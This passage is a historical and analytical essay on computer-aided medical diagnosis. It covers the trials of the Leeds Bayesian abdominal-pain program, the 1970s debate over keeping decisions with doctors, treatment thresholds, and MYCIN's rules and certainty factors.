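The evidence on deaths is weak. According to the abstract, observed mortality fell by 22%, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). The mortality percentages correspond to roughly 49 deaths in the baseline period and 116 in the much longer test period. Deaths associated with a bad management decision fell significantly, from 0.17% to 0.04% (p = 0.04), but this comparison involves only about seven deaths in the baseline period and five in the test period.

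### The defence of a before-and-after design

A comparison between two periods can't separate the computer's effect from that of anything else that changed between them. Adams and colleagues knew this and defended their design in a statistical footnote. They argued that randomly assigning patients would have been difficult to organise and would have made doctors use the system unnaturally. They also argued that the system worked partly by educating the doctor. This is a good argument against randomising patients, because a doctor who has learned to ask better questions can't forget them when the next patient is in the control group, but it doesn't rule out randomising doctors or whole hospitals.

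According to the footnote, the mix of patients and their rate of arrival were also similar in the two periods, and the same trends appeared in each hospital with a baseline. A change in one hospital's staff or policy could not have caused the same trends in all of them, but a national improvement in surgical care could have. The baseline was the year before a hospital installed the system "or a prototype". Leeds General Infirmary had been trying prototypes since 1971, so some of its baseline patients may date from many years before the test period.

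People also tend to work better when they know someone is studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Adams and colleagues said that the staggered design in four of the hospitals corrected for this. The correction works for comparisons between groups of doctors who were all taking part in the study, but much less well for comparisons between those doctors and their predecessors in the baseline period.

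### The form, the computer and the feedback

The most useful evidence comes from those four hospitals, where the researchers divided 112 doctors into four groups. All of the doctors used the structured form. One group had only the form, a second also had the computer, a third also received regular feedback on their own performance, and the fourth had both the computer and the feedback.

The first doctor's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with the form alone, and to 64.8% with the form and the computer. If the baseline is a fair comparison, the form accounts for 11 of the 19 percentage points gained. Using a statistical analysis, the team estimated that the form and the computer contributed about equally. Every hospital averaged at least 68% accuracy where doctors had all three kinds of help.

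In a later reanalysis, Friedman and Wyatt attributed much less of the doctors' improvement to the computer. They attributed 14 of the 27 percentage points gained after six months to the form, 13 to the monthly feedback and one to the computer's advice (the parts exceed the total because of rounding). Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006) describe the reanalysis in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, a review for the National Health Service.

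The computer added eight points in the original analysis and an estimated one point in the reanalysis, but both figures could be right if the computer and the feedback taught doctors much the same things. Doctors with only a form would then learn a good deal from the computer, while those who already received monthly feedback would have little left to learn from it. Liu and colleagues caution that the reanalysis relied on crude accuracy figures from a composite of studies with different designs. Still, it suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the printout, since those who never saw it did nearly as well.

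Adams and colleagues estimated that the project had saved £748,000 over two years, equivalent to £23 million a year across the health service. The hardware cost £2,500 and maintenance £500 a year, and some centres also paid an average of £3,000 a year for an assistant. They compared this cost with that of carrying on as before. When a later paper by de Dombal made the same comparison, Liu and colleagues objected that a hospital could also choose the paper form without the computer. At 2004 prices, a sheet of paper cost less than 50 pence and a handheld computer between £70 and £450. They calculated that if the two had a similar effect on patients, the paper form would be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective.

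### Why the program was right less often

The program's first diagnosis matched the final one in 3,911 of 5,739 cases, or 68.2%, compared with 91.8% on the Leeds ward in 1971. Doctors did not enter some patients because they thought the diagnosis was obvious. Including those patients would have raised the 68.2% to just over 70%.

Adams and colleagues pointed out that the original trial had involved registrars, while their own involved doctors of a more junior grade. Earlier trials in Airedale and Bangour had also involved junior doctors and had produced similar results. A newly qualified doctor is more likely to misjudge signs such as a rigid abdomen. The program also compared patients with an international database rather than with earlier patients from Leeds. Doctors in different countries may use the same words for different findings, and the database's prior probabilities may not match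 those of a British hospital.

The program had already scored only 69.9% on surgical disorders in the emergency department in Leeds, a short distance from the ward where it had scored above 90%, so the move to other towns was probably not the main reason for its lower accuracy there. In both the emergency department and the other towns, less experienced doctors were describing patients at an earlier stage, before the signs had become clear and before anyone had filtered out the cases that did not belong on a surgical ward.

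The program's lower accuracy outside Leeds weakens the case for following it. On the Leeds ward, a doctor who overrode it was usually wrong. In the eight hospitals, the program was right in 68.2% of the cases it analysed, first doctors in the test period in 65.3% of theirs, and the surgical teams, after investigation, in 74.2%. The patient groups differ, so the three can't be ranked precisely. But on these figures, a surgeon who has test results and has re-examined the patient has no general reason to defer to a calculation made from a junior doctor's first notes.

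### Who ran the computer

Adams and colleagues concluded that the system worked "reliably and effectively in routine practice". Hardware faults made the machines unavailable less than 1% of the time, but doctors filled in the form for only 9,751 of the 12,610 patients who should have had one (77.3%).

The researchers encouraged doctors to get an immediate answer from the computer for 7,757 patients, and reported that this happened in 75.1% of cases. Doctors ran the program themselves for 3,451 patients (44.5%), and a research assistant ran it for another 2,298. (These two counts add up to 74.1%, not 75.1%.) This falls short of routine use, because two in every five patients who got a computer diagnosis got it from a research assistant, whom an ordinary hospital would not employ.

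After the trial, the researchers surveyed 100 users, and 76 replied. Most had learned to use the form in two or three days and the computer in about a week. Almost all said the system had affected their practice, and 94.3% wanted it more widely available after modification. Only four (5.2%) disapproved of it on principle, but 30.3% said it was time-consuming when they were busy, which is when an inexperienced doctor may most need help. Because the survey went to users, it probably understates the objections of doctors who had avoided the computer.

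The authors also worried that doctors might "fall under the spell" of the computer and lose their humanity or their ability to make decisions, which they said would be a major disadvantage. They thought this had not happened, because the few hostile doctors had ignored the system and the rest appeared to have used it responsibly.

The evidence for that reassurance is thin. The tendency to follow a computer's advice when other evidence shows it to be wrong is now called automation bias. Measuring it would require counting the cases in which a doctor changed a correct diagnosis to match the program's wrong one. The study reports no such count, although the program was wrong about nearly a third of the patients it analysed. The overall improvement shows only that any such harm was smaller than the benefits of the whole package.

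### Sutton's test in Scotland

Three years later, Sutton's *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989) reported a much less favourable result. Sutton tested the abdominal pain program and an amended version on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals with different kinds of practice. The original was right in 48 to 59% of cases, the amended version in 56 to 62%, and the clinicians in 65%. He concluded that computer systems using Bayes' formula had "no useful role" in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

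Sutton's figures are strong evidence against relying on this program's diagnosis in those hospitals, where even the improved version did worse than the doctors, but they don't fully support his conclusion. A program that is right less often than a doctor can still help if it makes its mistakes on different patients, because a disagreement then gives the doctor a reason to look again. Testing whether it helps requires comparing doctors who have the program with doctors who don't, as the eight-centre study had tried to do. In a review earlier the same year, Sutton accepted that introducing the system had been associated with better care and outcomes, even though he considered the computer less accurate than clinicians and lacking in "common sense".

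The poor results in Scotland more likely came from the data that doctors entered, or from a database that did not fit their patients, than from the formula. *The Relative Accuracy of a Variety of Medical Diagnostic Programs*, a study from the 1990s, compared several kinds of program on 1,270 women with abdominal pain of suspected gynaecological origin. Programs that allowed for relationships between symptoms were not significantly more accurate than the simple Bayesian method, which the study describes as near-optimal. Another method, which diagnoses a patient by finding the most similar patients in the records, was at least as accurate, and the study describes it as preferable for clinical use because it was more accountable.

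The review by Liu and colleagues supports this reading. Across studies of many decision tools for abdominal pain, tools were considerably more accurate when researchers tested them at the site where they were developed. The relative diagnostic odds ratio, which compares how well tools separate patients with a disease from those without it in the two settings, was 8.2 (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 14.7). At that ratio, a tool that correctly classified 90% of both groups where it was developed would correctly classify only about 76% at other sites. Tools also did better in earlier studies and when their own developers ran the test (ratio 3.0), and the 1971 trial had all three advantages.

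There was a similar pattern among the hospitals in the eight-centre study. At Leeds General Infirmary, where the program began, the admission rate for patients with abdominal pain fell by about 24 percentage points. It fell by about 13 points at St James's, the other Leeds hospital, and by less than six at Whipps Cross Hospital in London, from 42.8% to 37.2%. However, St James's and Whipps Cross probably had fewer unnecessary admissions to prevent, because their admission rates were lower to begin with.

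De Dombal answered the sceptics with more data. In *Computer-aided decision support in acute abdominal pain* (1990), he argued that computer support was feasible, referring to studies that involved nearly 100,000 patients. According to Hasman, many of the hospitals in a European project covering 19 countries reproduced the British improvements. With so many patients and hospitals, the improvement is unlikely to have been due to chance. But these studies can't separate the effect of the program from that of the form and the attention that came with it, because they tested all three together, as the earlier work had.

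### Teaching instead of a terminal

Wellwood, Johannessen and Spiegelhalter tried to make that separation in a trial at Whipps Cross, published in 1992. Liu and colleagues describe it as a randomised trial that assigned doctors to four groups and included 5,193 patients. It was the only trial of the Leeds program's effect on care that met their standards. Doctors without any decision tool admitted 42.8% of their patients, while the three groups given different combinations of support admitted between 34.2% and 38.5%. The form appeared to account for the reduction, and Wellwood and colleagues recommended that the health service seriously consider using such forms routinely.

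The trial found no evidence of a difference in perforated appendices (p = 0.19) or negative laparotomies (p = 0.46). The only randomised evidence therefore does not support the two most impressive surgical results of 1986, though a trial in a single hospital might have missed a moderate effect.

There is also reason to be careful about the admissions figures, because the 1986 study counted 5,194 patients at Whipps Cross and its baseline admission rate was also exactly 42.8%. The two publications therefore seem to describe largely the same patients, and the group without a tool may be the old baseline period. If so, comparing that group with the others is another before-and-after comparison. The finding that the form did about as well as the computer would be less affected, because it depends on comparing the groups that had some support.

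De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam (1991) then tested whether the computer needed to be on the ward. Their paper, *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care in patients with acute abdominal pain?*, compared methods of supporting doctors in 12,506 patients at Whipps Cross and Airedale. Doctors with the form and live computer advice did better than doctors with only the form, but those with the form and a computer-based teaching package did at least as well as those with live advice.

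The authors thought this might interest people who were apprehensive about using diagnostic computers with real patients. It is also the most favourable evidence for leaving diagnosis to the doctor, since doctors who had practised with a teaching program did no worse without a printout. But the groups came from different periods, so the comparison is open to the same doubts as the earlier ones. The doctors were also inexperienced, and the program was only modestly accurate. A program that was right nine times in ten outside Leeds might have helped more at the bedside than any course.

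### Why use stayed limited

In 1987, seven district health authorities in the north-west of England began a trial of the system. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, found that only two still used it in routine patient management after 12 months. They interviewed people involved in the trial, including each district's chief executive, the consultant responsible for the system and the clerical staff. The main problems were that consultants did not support the system, junior doctors viewed it negatively, and there was too little clerical help.

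The lack of clerical help was a predictable problem, because assistants had run so many of the analyses in the eight-centre study. Consultants had the least to gain, because the program was meant for their juniors, and Adams and colleagues had said that it was no substitute for a consultant's opinion. But a junior doctor was unlikely to persist with a slow computer if the consultant took no interest in the result. Use also varied widely in six studies of decision tools in emergency departments, where Liu and colleagues found that doctors used the tools for between 10 and 77% of patients.

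Writing in 1999, Hasman identified time as the main problem. The desktop version took a doctor about five minutes per patient, which he considered far too long for someone seeing 15 to 20 patients a day. Doctors also had to learn and maintain a separate system just for abdominal pain, which only some of their patients had. Extending the program to gynaecological disorders and indigestion reduced its performance, and de Dombal concluded that such a program should deal with one clinical problem where possible.

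Moving the program between hospitals also took a lot of work. Doctors in different places interpreted the terms on the form differently, which Hasman thought could make the system dangerous, and a hospital had to train its staff before it could use the program properly. The Leeds team had agreed on definitions face to face, but each new hospital had to resolve the differences in interpretation again.

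As a remedy, Hasman proposed connecting such programs to an electronic patient record. Doctors would enter the findings once, as part of their normal notes, and a collection of narrow programs could use them. LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City already had such a system, HELP, which took its data from the hospital's information system. In most British hospitals of the 1980s, the doctor had to take the findings to a separate computer.

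Even if the program had been faster, some doctors would have seen no need for it. Hasman cites a study by Vissers and others of a computer system that advised junior doctors in an emergency department on treating fractures. Before they consulted it, the doctors were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses, but fewer than 60% of those diagnoses were correct. The figures may not apply exactly to abdominal pain. But the builders of the Leeds program had left doctors to decide when a second opinion was worth having, so doctors who didn't realize they were wrong would not ask for one.

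## The case made in the 1970s for leaving decisions with the doctor

Hospitals gave up the Leeds program partly because the machines were slow and there were too few clerks. In the 1970s, several physicians and a philosopher took up the separate question of why a doctor should make the decision even when the machine works. Between them, they made four claims: the numbers in these programs were unreliable, the programs could choose only from a fixed list of diseases, a probability is not enough to decide what to do, and somebody has to be responsible for the result.

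Complaints about bad data would weaken as the data improved, but a claim about what patients want might still hold for a program that never made a wrong diagnosis.

### Schwartz's forecast

Schwartz (1970), in *Medicine and the Computer*, expected computers to augment the physician's intellectual work and, in some cases, largely replace it, a prediction that went well beyond the Leeds team's ambitions. He thought this would affect the supply of doctors and the quality of care. He also expected psychological, organisational, legal, economic and technical problems, and argued that computers could be effective and acceptable only if people considered those problems first.

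Schwartz was warning about how to introduce computers, not arguing that doctors should keep making the diagnosis. The later trial of the Leeds program in north-west England showed that his concern about organisation was justified.

Three years later, Schwartz recommended a use of mathematics that left the doctor in charge. In *Decision analysis and clinical judgment*, Schwartz, Gorry and colleagues (1973) observed that medical schools taught facts but gave little formal attention to the logic of using them. They proposed that doctors use decision analysis for complex cases. Decision analysis is a fully developed version of Ledley and Lusted's third step, in which the value of each outcome is given a number (a "utility").

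Neither computer consultation nor decision analysis caught on quickly. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), published in the same journal as Schwartz's forecast, reported that few programs, if any, had an active role as consultants to physicians. In *Decision Analysis*, Davis (1989) wrote that decision analysis had not gained wide acceptance after almost 20 years, and attributed its slow uptake in family medicine to a lack of trained teachers and misconceptions about where the method applied.

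### Unreliable numbers

The angriest critic was Alvan Feinstein, a founder of clinical epidemiology, which uses statistics to study the care of patients. In *The haze of Bayes, the aerial palaces of decision analysis*, Feinstein (1977) complained that clinicians had become "infatuated" with mathematical models, which now appeared in journals meant to deal with clinical reality. He wrote that doctors needed to understand the models, if only for "intellectual self-defense".

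In a calmer critique, *Decision Theory in Medicine* (1978), Albert, a physician at the University of North Carolina, traces the phrase "computerized Ouija board" to Ransohoff and Feinstein's 1976 editorial, *Is decision analysis useful in clinical medicine?* People using a Ouija board spell out the messages themselves without realising it. The comparison implies that a doctor who feeds guesses into a formula gets the same guesses back with more authority than they deserve.

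This worry is fair for many decision analyses of the time, because Albert found that most took their probabilities from an expert's subjective estimates. It is less fair for the Leeds program, which used counts from 600 patients. But Albert pointed out that counts have a weakness too, because a doctor's patient may differ from the patients who were counted. Symptoms also change as a disease progresses.

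Choi, commenting on a later paper by Feinstein about diagnostic tests, agreed with him that reducing a disease to "yes" or "no" was a problem. An appendix in the first hours of inflammation produces fewer signs than one about to burst, yet a program with a single entry for appendicitis uses the same likelihood of each sign for both. It may therefore fit patients on a surgical ward better than those who have just arrived in the emergency department. A program could treat the stages as separate diseases, but its builders would need enough past cases of each.

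In *The Logic of Clinical Judgment*, published in a 1979 collection, the philosopher Suppes gave a different reason for trusting the doctor. People recognise faces and familiar smells reliably but describe them badly, and nobody could turn those descriptions into a workable set of rules. An experienced clinician's judgement may rest on the same kind of knowledge. Suppes also noted that doctors often have no rule for calculating the likelihood of new evidence, especially when it overlaps with what they already know. He respected both arguments and doubted that Bayes' theorem would ever produce satisfactory automatic diagnoses, but he still wanted researchers to push such methods as far as they could.

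The comparison with faces supports having a doctor examine the patient more than it supports letting the doctor combine the findings. A surgeon may see at once that a patient is seriously ill, and the Leeds program depended on such observations. Researchers can test whether he then weighs them well, and the 1971 trial suggested that registrars often did not.

Charniak (1983), in *The Bayesian Basis of Common Sense Medical Diagnosis*, responds to the problem of overlapping evidence with the example of hardened arteries, which sometimes lead to lung symptoms. A patient with one of these symptoms is likely to have others, so treating them as independent exaggerates the evidence. A doctor would explain that the disease has affected the left side of the heart, causing blood to back up into the lungs. A program can use the same intermediate step, estimating the probability of the heart problem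 from the lung symptoms and the probability of the disease from the heart problem. It can then account for many overlapping symptoms with one extra number.

This doesn't always work. Charniak's medical informant told him that doctors just have to learn how a second heart murmur changes the meaning of the first, and Charniak thought a program could store such combinations as special cases. His method reduces double counting, but it doesn't answer the Ouija board complaint, because he also assumed that doctors would supply the probabilities, at least to the nearest order of magnitude. On the Leeds patients, replacing counted frequencies with doctors' estimates had lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points.

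The more general Bayesian reply was that doctors can't avoid uncertain numbers by declining to write them down. The British statistician Dennis Lindley was a prominent advocate of this view. Biedermann (2013), in *Your uncertainty, your probability, your decision*, recalls that Lindley, in his 1973 foreword to a book by Bruno de Finetti, singled out the "delightful" idea that "we shall all be Bayesian by 2020". Lindley later wrote that politicians, lawyers and managers were making mistakes they could have avoided by understanding probability. Hall and Round (1990), in *Bayes Theorem for the Clinician*, made the same case to doctors, arguing that they already consider intuitively how common a disease is and how well the findings fit, often with serious bias, and that the theorem makes those assumptions explicit.

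Expressing a hunch as a number lets other people check it, though it does not make the hunch accurate. Rzepiński (2023), in *Subjectivity of pre-test probability value*, argues that priors in medicine need not be purely personal. Rzepiński follows the philosopher Donald Gillies in suggesting that a doctor can start from the frequency of a disease in a group with good statistics, then adjust it for what is unusual about the patient. Two doctors may still adjust it differently, and Rzepiński acknowledges that it is hard to decide what justifies an adjustment and how large it may be.

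Doctors also differ when they aren't asked for numbers. Taylor, Aitchison and McGirr (1971), in *Doctors as Decision-makers*, gave six clinicians identical cases of non-toxic goitre (a swollen thyroid gland) and found considerable variation in their routes to the correct diagnosis. This variation makes it harder to treat "clinical judgement" as a single standard that a program fails to meet, though it doesn't show that any of the six was wrong.

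The overall results also favoured the programs. In *Computer Aided Diagnosis – A Review of Research*, Wardle and Wardle (1978) compared models based on doctors' thinking, the physiology of disease and statistics. They reported that computers typically improved diagnostic accuracy by about 10%, and concluded that Bayesian models were likely to do best. If the 10% means percentage points, it is close to the 12-point gap in the 1971 Leeds trial. Herzig had found that Bayesian programs usually classified more than 70% of patients correctly, even though the patients' findings were not independent.

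These figures are good evidence that the numbers were sound enough to be useful, but weaker evidence that the probabilities were well calibrated. Albert was too optimistic in thinking, by 1978, that most of the problems with probability estimates had satisfactory solutions, given how the jaundice program's "certain" diagnoses had turned out and how badly the Leeds program would later do in Scotland. Still, these objections all concern the data and software of the time, and none would apply to a program whose probabilities were right.

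### A closed list

Besides criticizing the quality of the numbers, Albert questioned whether medical problems suited formal analysis. A formal decision problem needs a complete and fixed list of possible actions and outcomes, and he thought many medical problems could not meet even that modest requirement. One early analysis left out the possibility of an unsuspected diagnosis. Another compared ways of investigating a cancer but omitted the gallium scan, a new and less risky test that could replace one of those under study, and a follow-up publication had to add it. Albert expected such omissions when a problem was ambiguous or the technology was changing quickly.

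Patients with several diseases cause a similar difficulty. A program can treat each combination as a separate disease, but 500 diseases form 124,750 possible pairs and more than 20 million possible triples. Charniak conceded that Bayesian statistics probably had nothing useful to offer here. As a practical remedy, he suggested choosing the most probable disease after comparing it with others that explain the same findings, removing the findings it accounts for, and repeating the process with the rest. This method can fail when two diseases share a symptom, because the program may attribute the symptom only to the first disease it chooses.

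Doctors, like computers, work from incomplete lists of diseases, as Ledley and Lusted had pointed out, and a computer's list can remind a tired house surgeon of one he has forgotten. The danger is that the doctor and the program may omit the same disease.

Lengthening the Leeds program's list of diagnoses deals only with the last stage of the problem. Someone who walks into a clinic feeling unwell could have almost anything. By the time the program received a case, a doctor had decided that the main complaint was abdominal pain and that it had started recently, and had chosen how to describe it on the form. The doctor did this without the program's help, when the range of possibilities was widest.

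In *Clinical Judgment and Computers*, Blois (1980) argued that medical care involves many inferences, any of which a person can make by judgement and some of which a computer can make by calculation. He thought the evidence made it possible to identify the inferences a computer could make. But he considered "Where must we use human beings?" the more important question, and he expected tension between physicians and computer advocates to continue until somebody had explored it properly. Pople, who worked on a diagnostic program at the University of Pittsburgh, similarly attributed much of the medical profession's slow response to computer diagnosis to models that assumed the diagnostic task was already well structured. He made this argument in *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems*.

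Blois's argument for keeping the doctor involved is stronger than any complaint about the numbers, because it would apply even to a program that always named the right disease from the findings on its form. Somebody would still have to choose the form and fill it in. But a program that could question patients itself and consider the whole of medicine would need less of this help. Blois based the boundary between the doctor's work and the computer's on what computers could do, so it would move as they improved.

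### The same probability and a different decision

Suppose a program's list is complete and its probabilities are correct. A doctor still has to decide whether to treat. The rule from the jaundice example applies here too: treat when the probability $p$ exceeds $H/(H+B)$, where $B$ is the benefit to a patient with the disease and $H$ the harm to one without it. The rule follows from the expected gain from treatment, which is positive only above that threshold:

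$$pB-(1-p)H$$

Pauker and Kassirer set out this treatment threshold in 1975. *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, a commentary written 25 years later, counts their article among those that led to formal work on diagnostic and therapeutic reasoning.

In an invented example, a well-calibrated program gives each of two patients a 30% chance of appendicitis. One is young and fit. The other has severe heart disease, which makes an anaesthetic dangerous. Removing an inflamed appendix has a benefit of 10 units for each patient, because the second patient's greater risk from the operation is offset by a greater risk from a burst appendix. A needless operation does 2 units of harm to the fit patient and 10 to the other.

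| | Fit patient | Patient with heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of appendicitis | 30% | 30% |
| Benefit if the appendix is inflamed | 10 | 10 |
| Harm if it is not | 2 | 10 |
| Treatment threshold | 17% | 50% |
| Expected gain from operating | +1.6 | −4.0 |
| Better choice | Operate | Do not operate |

The program has given both patients the same correct answer, but the right treatment differs. It could differ even if the patients were physically identical. If the fit patient would lose a season's work after a needless operation, the harm of that operation might rise to 5 units. The threshold would then be 33%, and not operating would be slightly better.

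A surgeon can also wait or order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) therefore derives two thresholds for the probability of disease, which depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one.

The threshold also shows how accurate the probability needs to be. Doctors can test this by repeating the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible figures, which is called sensitivity analysis. If the fit patient's true chance of appendicitis is anywhere between 20% and 40%, operating is still better, so the exact figure does not matter. For the patient with a threshold of 33%, the same range includes the threshold, so the decision remains open. Albert warned that analysts usually varied the probabilities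 and the values separately, although both could be wrong at once.

Lindley and other Bayesians could readily accept that a probability is not a decision. Albert, citing Lindley, called utilities the cornerstone of decision analysis. The objection applies to programs that stop at the most probable diagnosis, as the Leeds program did. Albert noted that ranking diseases by probability alone treats them all as equally important, which doctors rarely do. Doctors will often investigate a 5% chance of something fatal and treatable before a 60% chance of something that will get better by itself.

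Bayesians could add that a doctor who refuses to assign values to outcomes still acts on such values. A surgeon who operates on a patient with a 30% chance of appendicitis, and considers only that chance, is acting as though a needless operation does less than 43% as much harm as a necessary one does good. Albert accepted that researchers could often infer doctors' values from their choices in this way. When researchers did so, they found signs that doctors valued outcomes inconsistently.

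If a program were always certain and always right, this argument would hold only where the benefits and harms of treatment are nearly balanced or patients would want different things. Suppes describes a patient who almost certainly has a particular infection, for which there is a standard treatment with little risk of serious side effects. Once the diagnosis is made, he writes, the main task of decision making is over. But a man who certainly has cancer may reasonably refuse a treatment that would give him a few more months and make him ill for most of them.

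### Whose values count

The threshold formula requires values for benefit and harm, and Albert thought obtaining them was the main unsolved problem. The standard method is to offer people gambles. Suppose someone prefers outcome A to B and B to C. If she is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C, then B is worth 2/3 on a scale where A is worth 1 and C is worth 0. Valuing pain, scars, disability and death this way takes a long time, and the answers reflect one person's preferences at one time.

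In most published analyses, researchers took a shortcut and either made up the values or asked the same expert physicians who had supplied the probabilities. Albert reports Kassirer's defence that people's values are often similar and that even a rough analysis is considerably better than informal reasoning. The defence seems right for a broken leg, but much less so for a choice between a longer life and a more comfortable one. *Making Patient-Specific Treatment Decisions Using Prognostic Variables and Utilities of Clinical Outcomes* shows that two different sets of values can lead to different treatments for the same patient, and presents this subjectivity as a strength of the method.

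The doctor's values are not necessarily the right ones, even if the doctor makes the decision. Albert described the physician as a "benevolent dictator" who decides for the patient, with some understanding of the patient's values. He considered this understanding a skill of a good clinician and thought it became harder as the cultural gap between doctor and patient widened. He also gave the patient a veto. Suppes likewise wrote that the final decision on treatment is normally the patient's, although he suspected that doctors usually make their preference obvious and most patients accept it.

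Doctors may not judge well on a patient's behalf. *Deciding Under Uncertainty*, on treating dangerous pressure in the skull, describes the "disability paradox", in which able-bodied people greatly underestimate the quality of life of people with a disability. A doctor who withholds a life-saving operation because he would not want to survive with a disability may be making this mistake.

Albert saw no simple way for an automated analysis to include a patient's own values, although a later program could prompt for them. He also described a simpler solution. A 1971 analysis by Bunch and Andrew listed the expected hospital days, days off work, amputations and deaths for each treatment in a table, and left the choice to the reader. Suppes was less hopeful about giving patients calculations. Using serious heart disease as an example, he thought only a very small minority of patients could use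 a numerical model to choose between bypass surgery, drugs and no treatment.

Somebody therefore has to explain the options and find out what the patient cares about. In the 1970s doctors were the obvious people to do this, and they would still have had to do it if a computer had made the correct diagnosis. But in a 1984 editorial, *Will Computers Dehumanize Medical Care and Education?*, Jason doubted that doctors would use any time computers saved them to talk to patients. He noted that American physicians earned more the more time they spent with technology, and quoted René Dubos's remark that "the measurable tends to drive out the important". Hospital days are easy to record in a table like Bunch and Andrew's, which has no column for fear of an operation.

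### Someone to answer for the result

The remaining argument is moral. A patient who is harmed may reasonably ask who decided, and why. On this argument, a person must make the decision because somebody must be able to explain it to her in good faith, make amends or lose their licence, and a program cannot. The Leeds team's comparison with a stethoscope relied on a similar idea, since nobody holds an instrument responsible for a diagnosis. *Medical Applications of Computers* (1984) states the conclusion with little argument, saying that computers can extend a physician's effectiveness "but only under the physician's direction".

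The weak step in the argument is the inference that a doctor who answers for a decision must work it out himself. Doctors already answer for treatment based on laboratory results they could not have produced themselves. A doctor could take responsibility for relying on a program in the same way, provided he had good evidence of how often it was right for patients like his. He would also have to answer for ignoring it. If a registrar on the Leeds ward had overridden the program and sent home a patient with appendicitis, his authority to make the decision would not have been enough to justify it.

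The moral argument shows only that some person or institution must have the power to change the decision and a duty to account for it. This does not have to be the clinician at the bedside. A hospital that buys a program, or the company that builds it, can investigate errors and compensate patients, and may be better placed than a junior doctor to prevent further errors. How the law divides liability between them is a separate question.

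Accounting for a decision also requires reasons that somebody can examine, and calculation has an advantage here. Albert mentions an analysis of sore throats by Giauque, which concluded that every member of a patient's family should have a throat culture even when the patient's own culture was negative. Albert thought this unwarranted, but asked whether the analysis or the doctor's intuition was at fault. A doctor can search the analysis for the assumption that produced the odd result more easily than he can examine his own intuition.

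A perfectly accurate program would leave doctors with fewer mistakes to answer for, but some patients would still die after reasonable operations, and others would still suspect that a doctor had put research or cost ahead of their interests. Albert described complaints about being "experimented upon" as disputes over whose values the doctor had used. A correct diagnosis does not resolve such a dispute, and the doctor can resolve it only if he had a real choice. He does not have one if he has only five minutes, cannot check the program and works in a hospital that expects him to agree with it.

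## MYCIN and INTERNIST-1, expert programs that stayed out of routine use

Doctors could not easily check the Leeds program's answers. It turned findings into probabilities by multiplying many frequencies, which is not how doctors think about a patient. In the early 1970s, researchers at several American universities began building "expert systems", which worked from specialists' rules or descriptions of diseases. One aim was to let doctors follow the systems' reasoning.

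### From frequencies to experts' rules

Anthony Gorry, who had built Bayesian programs in the 1960s, argued in 1973 that such programs contained no medical concepts and could not converse with a doctor or explain their conclusions. Shortliffe, Buchanan and Feigenbaum took up his argument in a 1979 review, *Knowledge Engineering for Medical Decision Making*. Shortliffe and Clancey later wrote in *Anticipating the Second Decade* that the concentration on accurate decisions had left out how to collect consistent data, capture an expert's judgement, explain the advice and fit a program into a doctor's day.

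Relying on experts was also practical, because nobody had counts like those from Leeds for all of internal medicine, and a specialist could write down a rule without waiting for a survey. But the specialist's numbers might be poor, as clinicians' estimates had been in Leeds.

### How MYCIN reasoned

MYCIN, the best known of these programs, came from Stanford University. It advised doctors on antibiotics for bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood) and later for meningitis (infection of the membranes around the brain). Patients with these infections can die before a laboratory has identified the organism, so MYCIN had to identify the likely organisms and choose drugs effective against them.

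MYCIN's knowledge consisted of if-then rules. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) calls them production rules. One rule is roughly that if the organism is gram-positive (it holds a particular laboratory dye), is round and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that it is a streptococcus.

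MYCIN applied its rules backwards, starting from the decision. To recommend a treatment, it had to establish whether the patient had an organism that needed treatment, so it searched for rules with conclusions about organisms. It then searched for rules that could settle the conditions of those rules, and repeated the process for each new rule. When no rule could settle a condition, such as the shape of the organism, it prompted the doctor for the answer.

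In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, MYCIN's builders say they chose this "backward chaining" largely to avoid having to interpret free text. A program that asks specific questions has to process only one- or two-word answers. But a doctor who already knew the crucial fact had to wait for the program to ask about it. Alain Bonnet, a visiting researcher, built a component called BAOBAB that let the doctor describe the patient at the start, but it never worked well enough for the team to include it.

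### Certainty factors

The 0.7 in the streptococcus rule is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). Wyatt (1999) explains the thinking behind it in *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*. An expert may say that some findings support a conclusion to a degree of 0.7 but refuse to say that they support its opposite to a degree of 0.3. Probability theory does not allow this, because the probabilities of a statement and its opposite must add to one. Shortliffe and Buchanan therefore treated belief and disbelief separately, and defined the certainty factor as the increase in belief minus the increase in disbelief.

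Suppose a doctor is sure of the organism's stain and shape but only 0.8 certain that it grows in chains. MYCIN took the weakest of the three conditions, 0.8, and multiplied it by the rule's own 0.7, which gives 0.56 for streptococcus. Now suppose that another rule, about where the infection began, supports streptococcus with a factor of 0.4. Two positive factors $x$ and $y$ combine as

$$x + y(1-x)$$

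so the new total is 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44, or about 0.74. The extra rule has closed 40% of the gap that remained between 0.56 and complete certainty.

Shortliffe and Buchanan also gave certainty factors a definition in terms of probability. When evidence $e$ favours a hypothesis $h$, its factor is the share of the remaining doubt that it removes:

$$CF = \frac{P(h \mid e) - P(h)}{1 - P(h)}$$

A certainty factor measures how far evidence has moved an opinion, but gives little indication of where the opinion started. Evidence that raises the probability of one disease from 10% to 40% gets a factor of 0.33, while evidence that raises another from 60% to 70% gets 0.25. A program that ranks diseases by certainty factor would therefore put the 40% disease above the 70% one.

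Certainty factors also relied on an independence assumption. Adams showed in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* that the rule for combining two factors agrees with probability theory if the findings are independent both among patients without the disease and among all patients. The second condition is implausible, because two findings that both point to a disease tend to occur in the same patients. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 10%, and each of two findings would raise it to 46% on its own (a factor of 0.4). MYCIN's rule combines them into a factor of 0.64, equivalent to a probability of 68%. Bayes' theorem with the usual independence assumption gives 87%.

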